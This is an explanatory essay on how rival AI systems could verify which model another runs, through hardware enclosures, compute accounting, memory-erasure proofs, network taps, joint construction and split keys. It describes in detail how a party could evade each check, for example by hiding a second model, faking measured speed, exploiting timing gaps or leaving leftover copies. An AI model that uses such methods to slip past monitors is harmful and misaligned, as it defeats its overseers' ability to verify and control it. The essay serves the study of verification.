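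Ansari argues that nobody should expect hardware to be tamper-proof against a state, and that a realistic aim is hardware that reveals tampering. The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with remote surveillance and careful accounting of nuclear material. That approach can work when cheating takes months and inspectors return regularly. But A could open the enclosure, copy a key and empty the fund in one night, and B would find the broken seal too late.

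If the sensors in FlexHEG's enclosure detected an intrusion, the enclosure would immediately erase the secrets inside and could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. If the only copy of the fund's key were inside, breaking in would destroy the key A was trying to steal. B would have to trust whoever built the enclosure and its sensors, instead of trusting A to leave the hardware alone.

No one has built such an enclosure for AI chips to the standard B would need. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and strong physical protection could take several years. Even then, an owner who could buy more of the same enclosures could practise on them until one opened without setting off the sensors.

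## Showing that no other model is running

Suppose B finds a chip maker it can trust and an enclosure that A can't open. B then knows that one of A's servers runs W, but A could be running M on the server next to it. PaulK, who answered the LessWrong question about proving what code a system runs, pointed out that logs and proofs can show that certain code ran, but not that no other code ran at the same time. PaulK thought B must know something about A's total computing resources to rule out other code.

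PaulK proposed using up the computing capacity that the agreed program leaves free. Say A's site has 1,000 processors and W fills 900 of them. B gives A a task that is hard to do but easy to check, and large enough to fill the other 100. If A has no other processors, answers that arrive on time show that it has none left to run M. But if A has another 100 that B doesn't know about, it can do B's task on those and run M on the 100 that B meant to occupy, and B would see the same answers.

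### Keeping the spare processors busy

PaulK suggested inverting hash functions. For example, B could send a random number and ask A for a second number such that the hash of the two numbers together begins with 40 zero bits. A can only find one by guessing, which takes about 1.1 trillion guesses on average. B can check the answer with a single hash.

If each of the 100 spare processors makes 10 billion guesses a second, together they solve about 3,270 puzzles an hour. That count typically varies by about 57 in either direction by chance. If A took ten processors away to run M, the count would fall by about 330, and B would notice. If A took only one, it would fall by about 33, and B would need more than a day of puzzles to be fairly sure.

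This works only if B knows how fast A can solve the puzzles. Another user in the thread, O O, objected that A could slow its hardware while B measured it, or find a faster algorithm than B expected. PaulK agreed that this would complicate matters and suggested that the parties standardise their hardware. That would help against this slowing, but A could still find a faster algorithm or hide a special-purpose machine. If the puzzle used Bitcoin's hash function, one Bitcoin-mining machine could make over 100 trillion guesses a second, a hundred times as many as all the spare processors together.

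Hashing also doesn't use the GPU's matrix multiplication circuits, so a better task would use the same parts of the chip as a language model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores tests of this kind for when B can't trust the GPU or the computer it's in. The tests use functions that a computer can't speed up by working in parallel, and others that need a lot of memory.

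O O also asked whether a party that had used up all its spare capacity would be vulnerable. PaulK thought it would, and could picture the arrangement only for short periods, such as during an important negotiation, or between very unequal parties, like a feudal lord who protects his vassals but gives them busywork so that they have no time to plot. A would be unlikely to accept B's protection, since B is the rival it has most reason to fear. If A and B both filled their spare capacity at the same time, a third party could attack either of them.

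Someone else in the thread proposed timing A's replies. If M has to query W before it answers, it uses slightly more computation than W alone, so its replies might come slightly late. To detect this, B would have to know A's speed very precisely, and A could hide the delay by using faster hardware than it had declared.

### Compute accounting

Researchers who study AI treaties call the general method *compute accounting*. The verifier estimates how much computing a site did and checks whether the declared jobs add up to that total. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a close enough match implies no large undeclared use of the clusters being counted. The match doesn't rule out undeclared use of other clusters.

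*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that FlexHEG's guarantee processor could also confirm that a chip was idle. If anyone builds it, A could keep some capacity in reserve instead of filling it with busywork jobs.

B needs to check A's description of its jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who says that 80% of a facility answers customers and 20% trains models, when the whole facility is training one model. Reruns would expose that lie, but they wouldn't show how much computing the real jobs needed.

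*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains the difficulty. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that officially took 10^25 operations may actually have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A could falsely claim to have repeated all those calculations and use a third of its computing for something else. If B assumed that A ran every job as efficiently as possible and treated any extra computing as suspicious, an honest A would look guilty whenever its software was inefficient. B also can't be sure that it knows the most efficient way to run W, because W might contain a hidden shortcut.

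The margin of error matters far more to B than to a treaty inspector. An inspector looking for a secret training run that needs thousands of chips can tolerate 1% of a site's computing going unexplained. At A's site, 1% is ten processors, and six B200s have enough memory for a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

### Filling the spare memory

M's weights have to be stored somewhere, so B could also try to fill A's memory. A *proof of secure erasure* shows that a device has overwritten its memory with data the verifier chose. In the simplest version, which *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) attributes to Perito and Tsudik, the verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold and asks for it back.

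Suppose A's GPU has 80 GB of memory and W takes up 60 GB. B sends 20 GB of random data to fill the rest. B then asks for blocks from random places in memory, including places that should contain W, and allows very little time for each reply. A can't compress random data, so it has to delete some to make room for M. If A deletes 1 GB of the 20, each request for random data has a 5% chance of hitting a deleted block, and 100 such requests have a 99.4% chance of hitting at least one.

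A *proof of space* is a similar test that shows a prover has set aside a certain amount of storage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains why the two aren't interchangeable. Proving that m units of storage are full can take memory that grows as m log m. This is acceptable when the aim is to show that a lot of storage is in use, but here the prover could hide M in the extra memory.

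Sending the random data takes time. A rack of servers can hold about 500 TB, counting its disks, and filling it over an ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. B could send a short seed instead and have A generate the data from it. But then A could keep only the seed, run M in the free memory, and regenerate each block when B asks for it. To prevent this, B makes each block depend on earlier ones:

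```
block n = H(n, the earlier blocks that n depends on)
```

To regenerate one missing block, A would first have to regenerate many others, and it wouldn't finish before the deadline. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how engineers tested this method. Their processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in the 1 millisecond they allowed for a reply. They therefore arranged the blocks so that regenerating any block that B might request took at least 65,536 hashes.

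The method calculates many intermediate blocks that it doesn't store. Treating 130 GiB of memory as a single structure would have meant calculating more than 2,000 blocks for each one stored, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into small pieces made this much faster. From their measurements, the engineers estimate 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA GB200 processors, excluding the disks. The disks could take more than 24 hours, because the drive the engineers tested slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after writing about 12 GiB.

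Every disk and server has to be full at the same time. If B filled one and then the next, A could move M back and forth between them.

The test also has two gaps that M could use. First, the computer needs some memory for its operating system, and Amodo Design hopes to keep the unwiped part below 1 GiB. That part would be too small for a large model, but it could hold an adapter that made W behave differently. Second, W needs working memory to produce text, so B must either stop W during the test or leave some memory free.

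### When the blocks are somewhere else

A could store B's 20 GB on another computer and keep M on the GPU. Whenever B asked for a block, A would fetch it and pass it on. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) says every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed that nobody could help the device in this way.

B could try to set a deadline too short for fetching. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives approximate times for the first three cases below. The last figure is the time a signal takes to travel through glass fibre.

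| What A has to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Read a block from the server's own memory | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Fetch a block from another server over a fast link | 1–2 microseconds |
| Read a block from a very fast disk | 3–6 microseconds |
| Exchange a message with B, 100 km away | About 1,000 microseconds |

A probe attached to A's server might detect an extra microsecond or two, but B couldn't from 100 km away, because ordinary variation in network delay would hide it. The 1 millisecond deadline in the tests above would give A time to fetch hundreds of blocks from a neighbouring server, one after another. Cankaya isn't aware of anyone who has used timing over a network to tell one server's memory from another's. The alternative is for A to unplug the network cable during the test, but B would need someone on site to check that A had done so.

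M could also be on the same machine but outside the GPU. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes repeated memory tests to keep a GPU too busy for hidden work. The note says the tests probably would not stop an NVIDIA H100 from passing work to the machine's CPU, and it calls the protocol very brittle. The version that lets the GPU do useful work during the tests relies on scrambling programs in a way that would make them enormously slower.

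Even a perfect wipe shows only that M wasn't in memory at that moment. A could load M again through the network as soon as the test ended. To prevent that, B would have to watch what goes in and out.

### Watching the cables

The System Overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya designed the system for two rival states that have agreed on rules for AI but trust neither each other nor each other's chips. Between A and B, it would work like this:

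1. B installs a *network tap* on each cable that connects a group of A's servers to the outside. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, copies the light passing through the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends B only the hashes. A receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes, to check that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. A stores the traffic and keeps a list of which computation produced each part.
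4. Later, B picks some hashes at random. A loads the matching traffic into computers in a sealed room on its own site. At least one of these computers is A's, one is B's and one belongs to a third party.
5. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and reruns the computation, using the information about rounding that Cankaya's exact replay needs. If they all agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

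A's weights, prompts and messages never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The two sides need to agree just on parts simple enough for both to inspect, such as the splitters and the devices that let light travel in only one direction. Each side still has to trust its own computers, but B doesn't have to trust the maker of A's GPUs.

B can even do the reruns on fast GPUs that it doesn't trust. A small computer that B does trust gives the GPU the inputs but not the output that A claimed, so a compromised GPU can't just copy that output and has to do the calculation. B's computer then compares the result with A's claim.

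The taps are meant to make M useless by keeping its results inside, but they don't show that M is absent. If M sent a message through a tapped cable, the message wouldn't match anything W would have produced from the recorded inputs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same principle to systems that can't reproduce every output exactly. The better an approved computation predicts each output, the less other information the output can carry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything passing between a whole data centre and the outside world.

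This would also deal with some of the false reports that reruns miss. If W's inputs must all come from recorded traffic or from W's own earlier outputs, A can't use M inside the site to put an invented note into W's memory. A could still run M elsewhere and send the note in as an ordinary message.

M might also send data without using the cables, for example by radio or by varying how much power a server draws. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to limit such leaks to a few thousand bits per second. Based on three weeks of research, it estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the servers.

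At 1,000 bits per second, A would need over 250 years to smuggle out a terabyte of weights, so the bandwidth limit is a strong defence against secretly training a large model and taking it away. But an order to move the fund might be 1,000 bits long, and M could send it in a second.

### What nobody has tested

Cankaya calls the design a working draft and invites readers to find mistakes in it. Many of the parts exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But the System Overview lists basic questions that remain open:

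- what the traffic in and out of an AI data centre consists of, and whether A's logs could explain all of it;
- whether simple splitters work on the fastest links between AI servers;
- how to install the taps, and supply them with power, without creating new leaks;
- whether a team of skilled attackers could run hidden work and get the results out.

The design also assumes that A has something to lose if B catches it. It records everything and checks a random sample afterwards, which deters a state that wants to preserve a treaty. In the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a reader pointed out that this may not deter a misaligned AI, which might not care what happens after it is caught. It also may not deter an A that could take the whole fund at once. The design doesn't let B check messages before they leave the site.

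Another reader in the same discussion thought exact reruns would force A to re-engineer all its software. Cankaya replied that most software for running models already gives repeatable results, and the reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. The reader also warned that if the programs that judge A's records often flag innocent work, A could cheat about as often as false alarms occur and wait for B to start ignoring alarms. Cankaya's draft says that the two sides must agree in advance how to investigate an alarm, but does not specify a procedure.

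*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) also combines recorded hashes with later checks, but proposes doing the checks in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Building such a centre would itself require a way for two rivals to watch each other work.

### A second model at another site

Taps, memory tests and compute accounting only work in places that B knows about. In the LessWrong thread *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that MIRI's design fails if A can build a data centre B doesn't know about. The reader said that both sides would need, at least, a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but left it out of the design because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

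A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Some proposals check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that an owner might extract the key and sign replies from another location. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests they recognised up to 100% of the GPUs they had seen before.

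A registry also has to be almost perfect to be useful to B. If the world has 10 million advanced chips and the registry accounts for 99.99% of them, the missing 1,000 could fill 125 eight-chip servers, and A needs only one server to run M. A might not even need to own a chip. Ansari discusses rules that would make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but notes that a customer turned away by one company could split the work among several others.

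Electricity use can reveal large sites. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Inspectors could look for a load like that in power records, or for the heat of a hidden data centre in infrared images. But they couldn't easily tell AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms. A server with eight GPUs uses roughly 10 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out in a small factory.

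Registries and power records could therefore make it hard for A to train a large new model in secret, but they can't rule out a model that A trained before the agreement, or a small one adapted from weights that anyone can download. M also doesn't have to be running when B looks. A could keep it on a disk, where it uses no power or computing, and load it onto a rented server on the last day.

Isolating A's known site from the network could stop M from sending instructions or false reports to W, as long as B had found every cable and no one carried messages in by hand. It wouldn't reveal M or stop M from running elsewhere, and M could still act directly, using any passwords, bank account details or keys that A had copied before B arrived. B has no practical way to search the world for M, but it might be able to make sure M can't command the fund.

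## Physical inspection, joint construction and handing over control

So far B has judged A's machine from outside, through logs, proofs and signed reports. If A lets B's instruments into the room, B can read the machine's memory and compare the contents with W. A can also let B watch while A builds a replacement, or put the fund under a key that A can't use alone.

### Reading the machine's memory

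In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a user called Max H suggested connecting a debugger or an oscilloscope to the other AI's processor, copying its memory, and working out from the copy what program it runs. With A's server, the inspection might go like this:

1. A pauses the machine between two tokens, so that the memory doesn't change while B reads it.
2. B's instruments copy the memory of the processor and the GPUs, and note which instruction each one will carry out next.
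3. B puts the weights back into the order of the committed file, since A will have divided them among several GPUs, and calculates the Merkle root.
4. B studies the rest of the copy to check that the program uses these weights and no others.

A link that carries 50 GB a second would copy a terabyte in 20 seconds. It is harder to reach the data without relying on circuits that might misreport it. A chip's debugging port is part of the chip, so an altered chip could send B the contents of W through it while computing with M. B could instead tap the wires between the processor and its memory, as TEE.fail did, but doing this to a GPU would risk destroying it. B would also need A to turn off memory encryption, which in a TEE would hide the contents from both A and B.

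Max H conceded that attaching an oscilloscope to the hardware that runs today's AI systems isn't realistic. An AI that wanted others to inspect it might have to fold itself up into something that runs on one simple processor with no network connection. Another user, Kenny, asked what anyone could learn about the expanded AI by inspecting the folded-up one. If A had to shrink W to fit the simple processor, B would be inspecting a different model from the one it had studied.

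People in the same thread disagreed about whether B could ever rule out a trick it hadn't thought of. Max H compared the inspection to airport security, whose designers don't have to be cleverer than every traveller as long as they make smuggling harder than leaving the contraband at home. O O replied that airport staff know roughly what people smuggle and can survive a mistake, whereas an AI facing a rival knows neither the rival's methods nor how much harm a mistake would do. B is closer to O O's description, because it could lose the whole fund by missing one trick.

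Even a flawless inspection shows the system's state at only one moment. Once B's inspectors leave, A could load a terabyte of different weights from a fast disk in under two minutes.

### Measuring equipment that neither side trusts

B won't rely on instruments that A supplies. A has reason to fear B's instruments, because they could copy A's prompts and memory or leave something behind in the machine.

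Arms-control inspectors face this problem when they try to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead. The host country worries that the inspectors' detector will record the warhead's design, while the inspectors worry that a detector from the host will approve a fake. Engineers designed the *information barrier* to address both concerns. It measures the radiation, compares the result with limits that both sides have agreed, and shows only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway began work on a joint version in 2007.

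Both sides can study the design, but each also has to know that the actual device follows it. One way to check is to build several identical copies:

1. The host examines the copies for anything that could store or transmit secrets.
2. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and take the others home to dismantle.
3. The host keeps the copy that took the measurement, in case it recorded something.

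This works like the random sampling of chips, so a host that altered one of ten copies would have only a 10% chance of success.

In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier they had built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. The chips' makers could hardly have planned to fool a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, so people can examine its circuits under a microscope.

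A and B could build a similar device that reads memory, compares it with the committed root, and shows a green light for a match. This would keep A's prompts private, but it would be slow. A 6502 runs at about a million steps a second, so reading a terabyte would take over 11 days even at one byte per step, before any hashing. At that rate, it could read 1,000 random one-megabyte blocks in about 17 minutes. That sample would expose a fine-tuned copy of W, which would normally differ from W in most blocks, but it could miss an adapter stored elsewhere. A faster reader would need modern chips, so A and B would again have to trust billions of transistors.

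### Inspectors who stay

American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2009. They could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile limited by the treaty. A and B could have a similar permanent presence if they put their machines in the same building (*co-location*) and kept their instruments running.

Co-location would make some of the earlier tests more useful. Light crosses a metre of glass fibre in about 5 nanoseconds, so an instrument beside A's server could detect the extra microsecond needed to fetch a block from another server. If A had agreed, B could also act on what it saw, for example by cutting the power before an order left the building.

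Two AIs in the same building could also hurt each other. Max H gave the example of two hostile governments that exchange hostages in a neutral country. Each brings armed guards and extra hostages, and threatens to shoot the extras if the other side cheats. Another user observed that this changes each side's incentive to cheat but doesn't prove anything about its intentions. A and B could do the same by each leaving something valuable within the other's reach. What A leaves would have to be worth more to A than the fund, and A would have to believe that B wouldn't destroy it anyway.

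A missile is large, though, while an order to move the fund can be smaller than a text message. The inspectors at Votkinsk also learned nothing about other factories. Co-location has the same limit, because B sees only the machines that A brings.

### Tim Freeman's proposal

An existing machine has a past that B didn't see. Tim Freeman proposed a way around this on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technologies. To prove that it runs source code S, A lets a new machine replace it:

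1. A agrees that a new machine, A′, will take its place.
2. A and B both monitor the process that manufactures A′.
3. Both observe that the finished A′ runs S.
4. A gives A′ all its resources and shuts down.

For a neural network, S would be W and the software that runs it. A and B wouldn't have to retrain W. They could start with empty hardware, copy the file onto it, and compare its root with the commitment.

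The first three steps prove something only about A′. If A stopped there, it would be like the AI in Stiennon's example, which presents a cooperative program while a different one makes the decisions. The fourth step makes the proof useful by handing control to A′, which B has watched from the beginning. Freeman's method doesn't try to establish what A was running.

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AIs with cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts, and put up with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep its managers from serving their own interests for as long as it exists. Two AIs that built a third one to pursue their combined goals would only have to verify it during construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than verifying what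 an existing AI is running.

That is plausible for software, because a machine that starts empty has no old files or background programs, and B can see everything that is loaded onto it. But A and B can't see what went into any chips they buy from a factory, and destroying a random sample for inspection only lowers the risk that something is hidden in the rest.

### Dai's merged machine

In 2009 Dai extended Freeman's proposal and called the technology *secure joint construction*. In his version, B also hands its resources to the new machine and shuts down. The new machine then acts for both, running a program that both have approved.

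Dai argued that this would let AIs enforce agreements without a trusted third party. Contracts between people usually depend on a court, but here the agreement is part of the program that controls the resources, so neither side can break it afterwards. This improved on his 2008 email, which also considered AIs that rewrite themselves to share a goal. In that email he suggested that a trusted third party might verify the changes, and asked who could do so once only two groups remained.

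Dai's claim holds for judges and notaries, but if A and B buy components for the new machine, they still depend on the manufacturers. To avoid relying on any third party, they would have to make the components themselves or inspect them well enough that the manufacturers' honesty no longer mattered. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the technology would exist.

A and B would also have to agree on what the merged machine should do. Dai first imagined it maximising a weighted combination of their goals. With poorly chosen weights, however, the machine might leave one of them worse off than if it had stayed out. He later preferred cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve with binding agreements, because its solutions ensure that each AI has enough reason to join.

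Nobody knows how to write such a combined goal into a neural network. Developers combine related models by averaging their weights, but this doesn't ensure that the result will pursue a compromise between their goals. A and B might find it easier to agree on a simple program that carries out one specific deal.

### The fallback rule

Suppose A and B have built the merged machine, and A has to hand over its resources first. B could then keep its own resources and leave A with nothing to bargain with. Dai's answer was to program the machine in advance so that, if only one party transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted alone. It carries out the joint plan only when both have transferred.

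Suppose that A would earn 5 alone and B would earn 4, while the joint plan would give A 7 and B 6:

| Who transfers | What the machine does | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Carries out the joint plan | 7 | 6 |
| Only A | Acts as A would have | 5 | 4 |
| Only B | Acts as B would have | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | Nothing | 5 | 4 |

A never loses by transferring, and it gains 2 if B also transfers. The same is true of B, so neither needs the other to move first.

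The table assumes the machine can detect whether a transfer has happened. If B hands over 90% of its resources and hides the rest, the rule has to specify whether that counts as a transfer. The machine must also be able to act as A would have, so A has to load its private plans as well as W. If B can read the machine's memory, B learns those plans and can use them after refusing to transfer. A could encrypt the plans so that only the machine could decrypt them, but then B would have to accept a file it couldn't inspect. Gathering A's resources in one known place may also make them easier for B to attack.

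One commenter proposed a gradual transfer. If A and B took turns handing over 1% of their resources at a time, neither would ever be more than 1% ahead. Another agreed that this might be nice, but argued that a method that put none of the resources at risk would also make a single transfer safe. Some resources, such as a licence or an obligation that an outsider owes to A, can't be divided.

### Merging and swapping source code

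Dai conjectured that merging allows the same cooperation as reading each other's source code, and two commenters proved this in a simplified setting. In their first game, the players merge. Each submits a plan for both players and its own fallback strategy. If the plans match, the machine carries them out. Otherwise, each player's fallback applies. In the second game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move.

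They found that in both games, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player's security level is 1, which it can guarantee by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so it can be an equilibrium in both games. Each player submits the cooperative plan with "defect" as the fallback, and neither can gain by submitting anything else.

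The two games differed at first when an agreement involved chance. Suppose the players want to toss a coin to decide who gets the 3 and who gets the 0, which is worth 1.5 to each on average. Two programs can do this by each supplying a random number and using the sum. The games became equivalent again once the commenters let the merged machine's plan include a coin toss. Dai pointed out that the programs had to exchange their numbers simultaneously, or the one that went second could choose the result. Publishing hashes of the numbers first, as A and B did with the random seed, would prevent this, unless one program then refused to reveal its number.

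One critic thought that merging added nothing, because two AIs that coordinate perfectly already behave like one machine spread over two places. Dai replied that a single machine makes it easier to see how the transfer can be safe. The proof supports the critic on what A and B could agree to. It doesn't compare the effort of checking an old machine with that of watching a new one, because both games assume that the check works.

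### Hidden successors and incomplete transfers

O O objected that A could secretly build a second successor that defects, or could simply not shut down. A commenter who favoured joint construction answered that the originals would lose out to the new machine, because only it could cooperate with both sides, and that B wouldn't trust a secret successor. O O still objected that a secret successor could strike while the others were cooperating, and wouldn't need B's trust to do that.

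The reply works only if A has handed over all its resources. A leftover copy of A that owns nothing would have to steal or earn new resources while competing with a machine that holds everything A and B once had. If A has kept a tenth of its money and a few servers, the copy is much more dangerous.

O O also argued that joint construction just moves the problem, since B now has to trust the new machine instead of A. The commenter saw a large difference between the two cases. When B inspects A's machine, A controls the surroundings and has a strong reason to deceive B. On neutral ground, both have equally little control, and neither risks exposing its secrets. The commenter offered the United Nations as a precedent, which its founders fund and watch closely. O O replied that the UN hadn't stopped a single war. Its founders also kept their own armies, so they skipped the handover that Freeman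 proposes.

Handing over everything may be harder than building the machine. A can give up a key and keep a copy. People or programs loyal to A might keep following its orders, so B would need evidence about them too. A could also remember how to break into a system it no longer owns. The merged machine can change passwords, move money to new accounts and tell outsiders to deal only with it, but only for resources it knows about.

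### Distance

If A and B are far apart, at least one of them has to send instruments to the building site and rely on whoever carries them. A commenter on Dai's proposal thought the speed of light might make joint construction infeasible, and Dai agreed that it could. On Earth the delay is minor, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world through fibre. A signal between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes, so a single merged machine couldn't handle anything urgent at both ends.

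A and B could build one copy at each end, but O O asked what would stop the two copies from diverging. They would receive different information, so they might reach different decisions even with the same weights. Each side would also have more influence over the copy near it, which brings back the problem that neutral ground was supposed to solve.

### Compromised tools

Both parties watch the new machine through tools, and a compromised tool could show them a clean machine that isn't clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated how deep such a flaw can go in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into instructions for a processor. Thompson's altered compiler had two tricks:

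1. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password.
2. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both tricks to the copy.

Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would put the tricks back. If A supplied the compiler for A′, B could approve every line of S and still get a machine that obeys A.

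David A. Wheeler developed a test called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose B suspects A's compiler, C, and has an unrelated compiler of its own, T:

```
stage 1 = the source of C, compiled with T
stage 2 = the source of C, compiled with stage 1
```

Stage 1 differs from C because T produces different instructions, but it should do the same job. Stage 2 should therefore match, bit for bit, what C produces when it compiles its own source. If compiling always gives the same result and the two differ, something is wrong. If they match, C contains nothing that its source doesn't show, unless T contains the same hidden code.

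B can write T itself, without an outsider's help. T can be slow and basic because it only has to compile C once. A can run the same test with its own T.

The test doesn't cover the computer that runs the compilers. Thompson warned that a flaw in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect. A and B could each repeat every step on their own computers and stop if the results differed. A would then have to corrupt B's equipment to fool B. But if both bought their processors from the same factory, one hidden circuit could fool both.

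### Keys that only the checked program can use

A and B can get part of the effect of Freeman's proposal without building a new machine. Instead of handing all its resources to A′, A puts the fund under a key that only a particular program can use. TEEs provide for this through *sealing*. The processor derives an encryption key from its own secret and the measurement of the program that asks for it:

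```
sealing key = derive(chip's secret, measurement)
```

The program that runs W generates the key to the fund inside the TEE, so that A can't keep a copy. It then encrypts the key with the sealing key and stores the encrypted key on A's disk. If A starts M instead, the measurement changes, the processor derives a different sealing key, and M can't decrypt the key to the fund.

Some processors can also tie the sealing key to whoever signed the program rather than to the program itself, so that an updated version can open old files. B should refuse this option if A is the signer, because A could sign an "update" that contains M.

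A could also try restoring an old file. Suppose the program may spend 1,000 a day and records its spending in a sealed file. After it has spent the 1,000, A puts back the file from that morning, and the program finds no record of the spending. To prevent this, the program needs a counter that A can't turn back.

Sealing relies on the same hardware as attestation, so an attack like TEE.fail could defeat it.

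### Keys split between the parties

With a *split key*, neither party ever has the whole key, so neither has to trust the other's hardware. A and B can create one from the small numbers in the key exchange described earlier:

```
A picks 6 and publishes     5^6  mod 23 = 8
B picks 15 and publishes    5^15 mod 23 = 19
Shared public key           8 × 19 mod 23 = 14
```

The private key that belongs to 14 is 6 + 15 = 21, which nobody has written down anywhere. To sign an order, A and B each pick a new random number, rA and rB. They calculate a number c from the order and from public values based on rA and rB, and each then sends half of the signature:

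```
A sends    rA + c × 6
B sends    rB + c × 15
Sum        (rA + rB) + c × 21
```

The sum is a valid signature for the public key 14. The random numbers hide the 6 and the 15, so neither party learns the other's secret, which it would need to sign the next order alone.

B must keep its number, 19, hidden until A has committed to a number. Otherwise A could publish 21 instead of 8. Since 21 × 19 leaves a remainder of 8, the shared public key would be 8, and A already knows the private key for 8, which is 6. A and B can prevent this by exchanging hashes of their numbers before revealing them.

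This takes very little computation, because an ordinary computer can produce its half of a signature in a fraction of a second. A can also seal its half inside a TEE that runs W. To steal the fund, M would then have to break into the TEE and get B to sign.

### Computing on split data

Splitting a key gives each party a veto. *Secure two-party computation*, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1982, extends the idea to whole programs, which A and B run together on data that neither can see in full. It is the closest digital counterpart to a jointly built machine, because the machine exists only as messages between A's computer and B's, and each party trusts its own computer.

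Suppose running W involves multiplying an input of 9 by a weight of 3. A and B hold shares of the input, 4 and 5, which add up to 9. A multiplies its share by 3 to get 12, B does the same to get 15, and the results add up to 27, the correct answer. In a real system the shares are large random numbers, so neither share alone reveals anything about the input. Since both parties know W, they can do every multiplication by a weight this way without exchanging messages.

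Other steps need both shares at once. For example, many networks have to check whether a number is positive. If A holds −7 and B holds 5, the number is −2, but neither can tell its sign from one share alone. They have to run a cryptographic exchange for each such check and each multiplication of two hidden numbers, and a language model needs an enormous number of these exchanges.

A could cheat by changing its share. To catch this, some protocols attach a tag to each hidden value. The tag equals the value times a secret key that the parties hold in shares. If A adds 100 to its share, it can't correct the tag to match, because it doesn't know the key.

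BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, took about 14 minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take almost five days. SIGMA, published in 2024, ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in about 44 seconds with GPUs, but it needs matching random data prepared in advance. Either an outside dealer prepares the data, which makes the dealer a trusted third party, or A and B do the extra work of preparing it themselves.

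These figures are only an indirect guide to how much work A and B would have to do. Both systems hide the weights from one party, which makes the multiplications take much more work than they would with a disclosed W. But both also assume that the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn each other's secrets. A and B would also need protection against a party that sends false messages, which adds work. Even if the time fell a hundredfold, BumbleBee would need over an hour for that 500-token reply, and a frontier model is far larger than LLaMA-7B.

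### Cleve's limit on fairness

One party usually learns the result of a joint computation first and can then stop before the other learns it. Suppose A and B toss a coin for something they can't divide. Each publishes the hash of a random bit, and then B reveals its bit. A now knows who has won, and if it has lost, it can claim that its computer has crashed instead of revealing its own bit. If B then insists on a new toss that A can't influence, A wins half of those too, so its total chance of winning is 75%. If B instead treats any crash as a loss for A, A loses whenever its computer really crashes, and B has a reason to cause crashes.

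More rounds help but never fully solve the problem. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any two-party coin toss with a fixed number of rounds r, one of the parties can shift the odds by an amount at least proportional to 1/r. Later researchers found that some other computations can be perfectly fair, but Cleve's proof means that no method can make every computation perfectly fair.

How much this matters depends on what A and B are signing. If a single order divides the fund between them, A may get the complete signature first, but using it also pays B, so the worst A can do is delay. If A is paying for a secret that B holds, the payment and the secret are handed over separately, and whoever receives theirs first can keep it without handing over the other.

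### Why control can matter more than finding every hidden model

Showing that M can't spend the fund is easier for B than showing that M doesn't exist, because B only needs to know about the key rather than every computer A could use. If the key has two halves and B holds one, M can't move the money, no matter where it runs.

In the simplest agreement, A and B agree not to touch the fund before a certain date. B can enforce this without knowing anything about W, by withholding its half of the signature until then. A can run W, M or anything else in the meantime.

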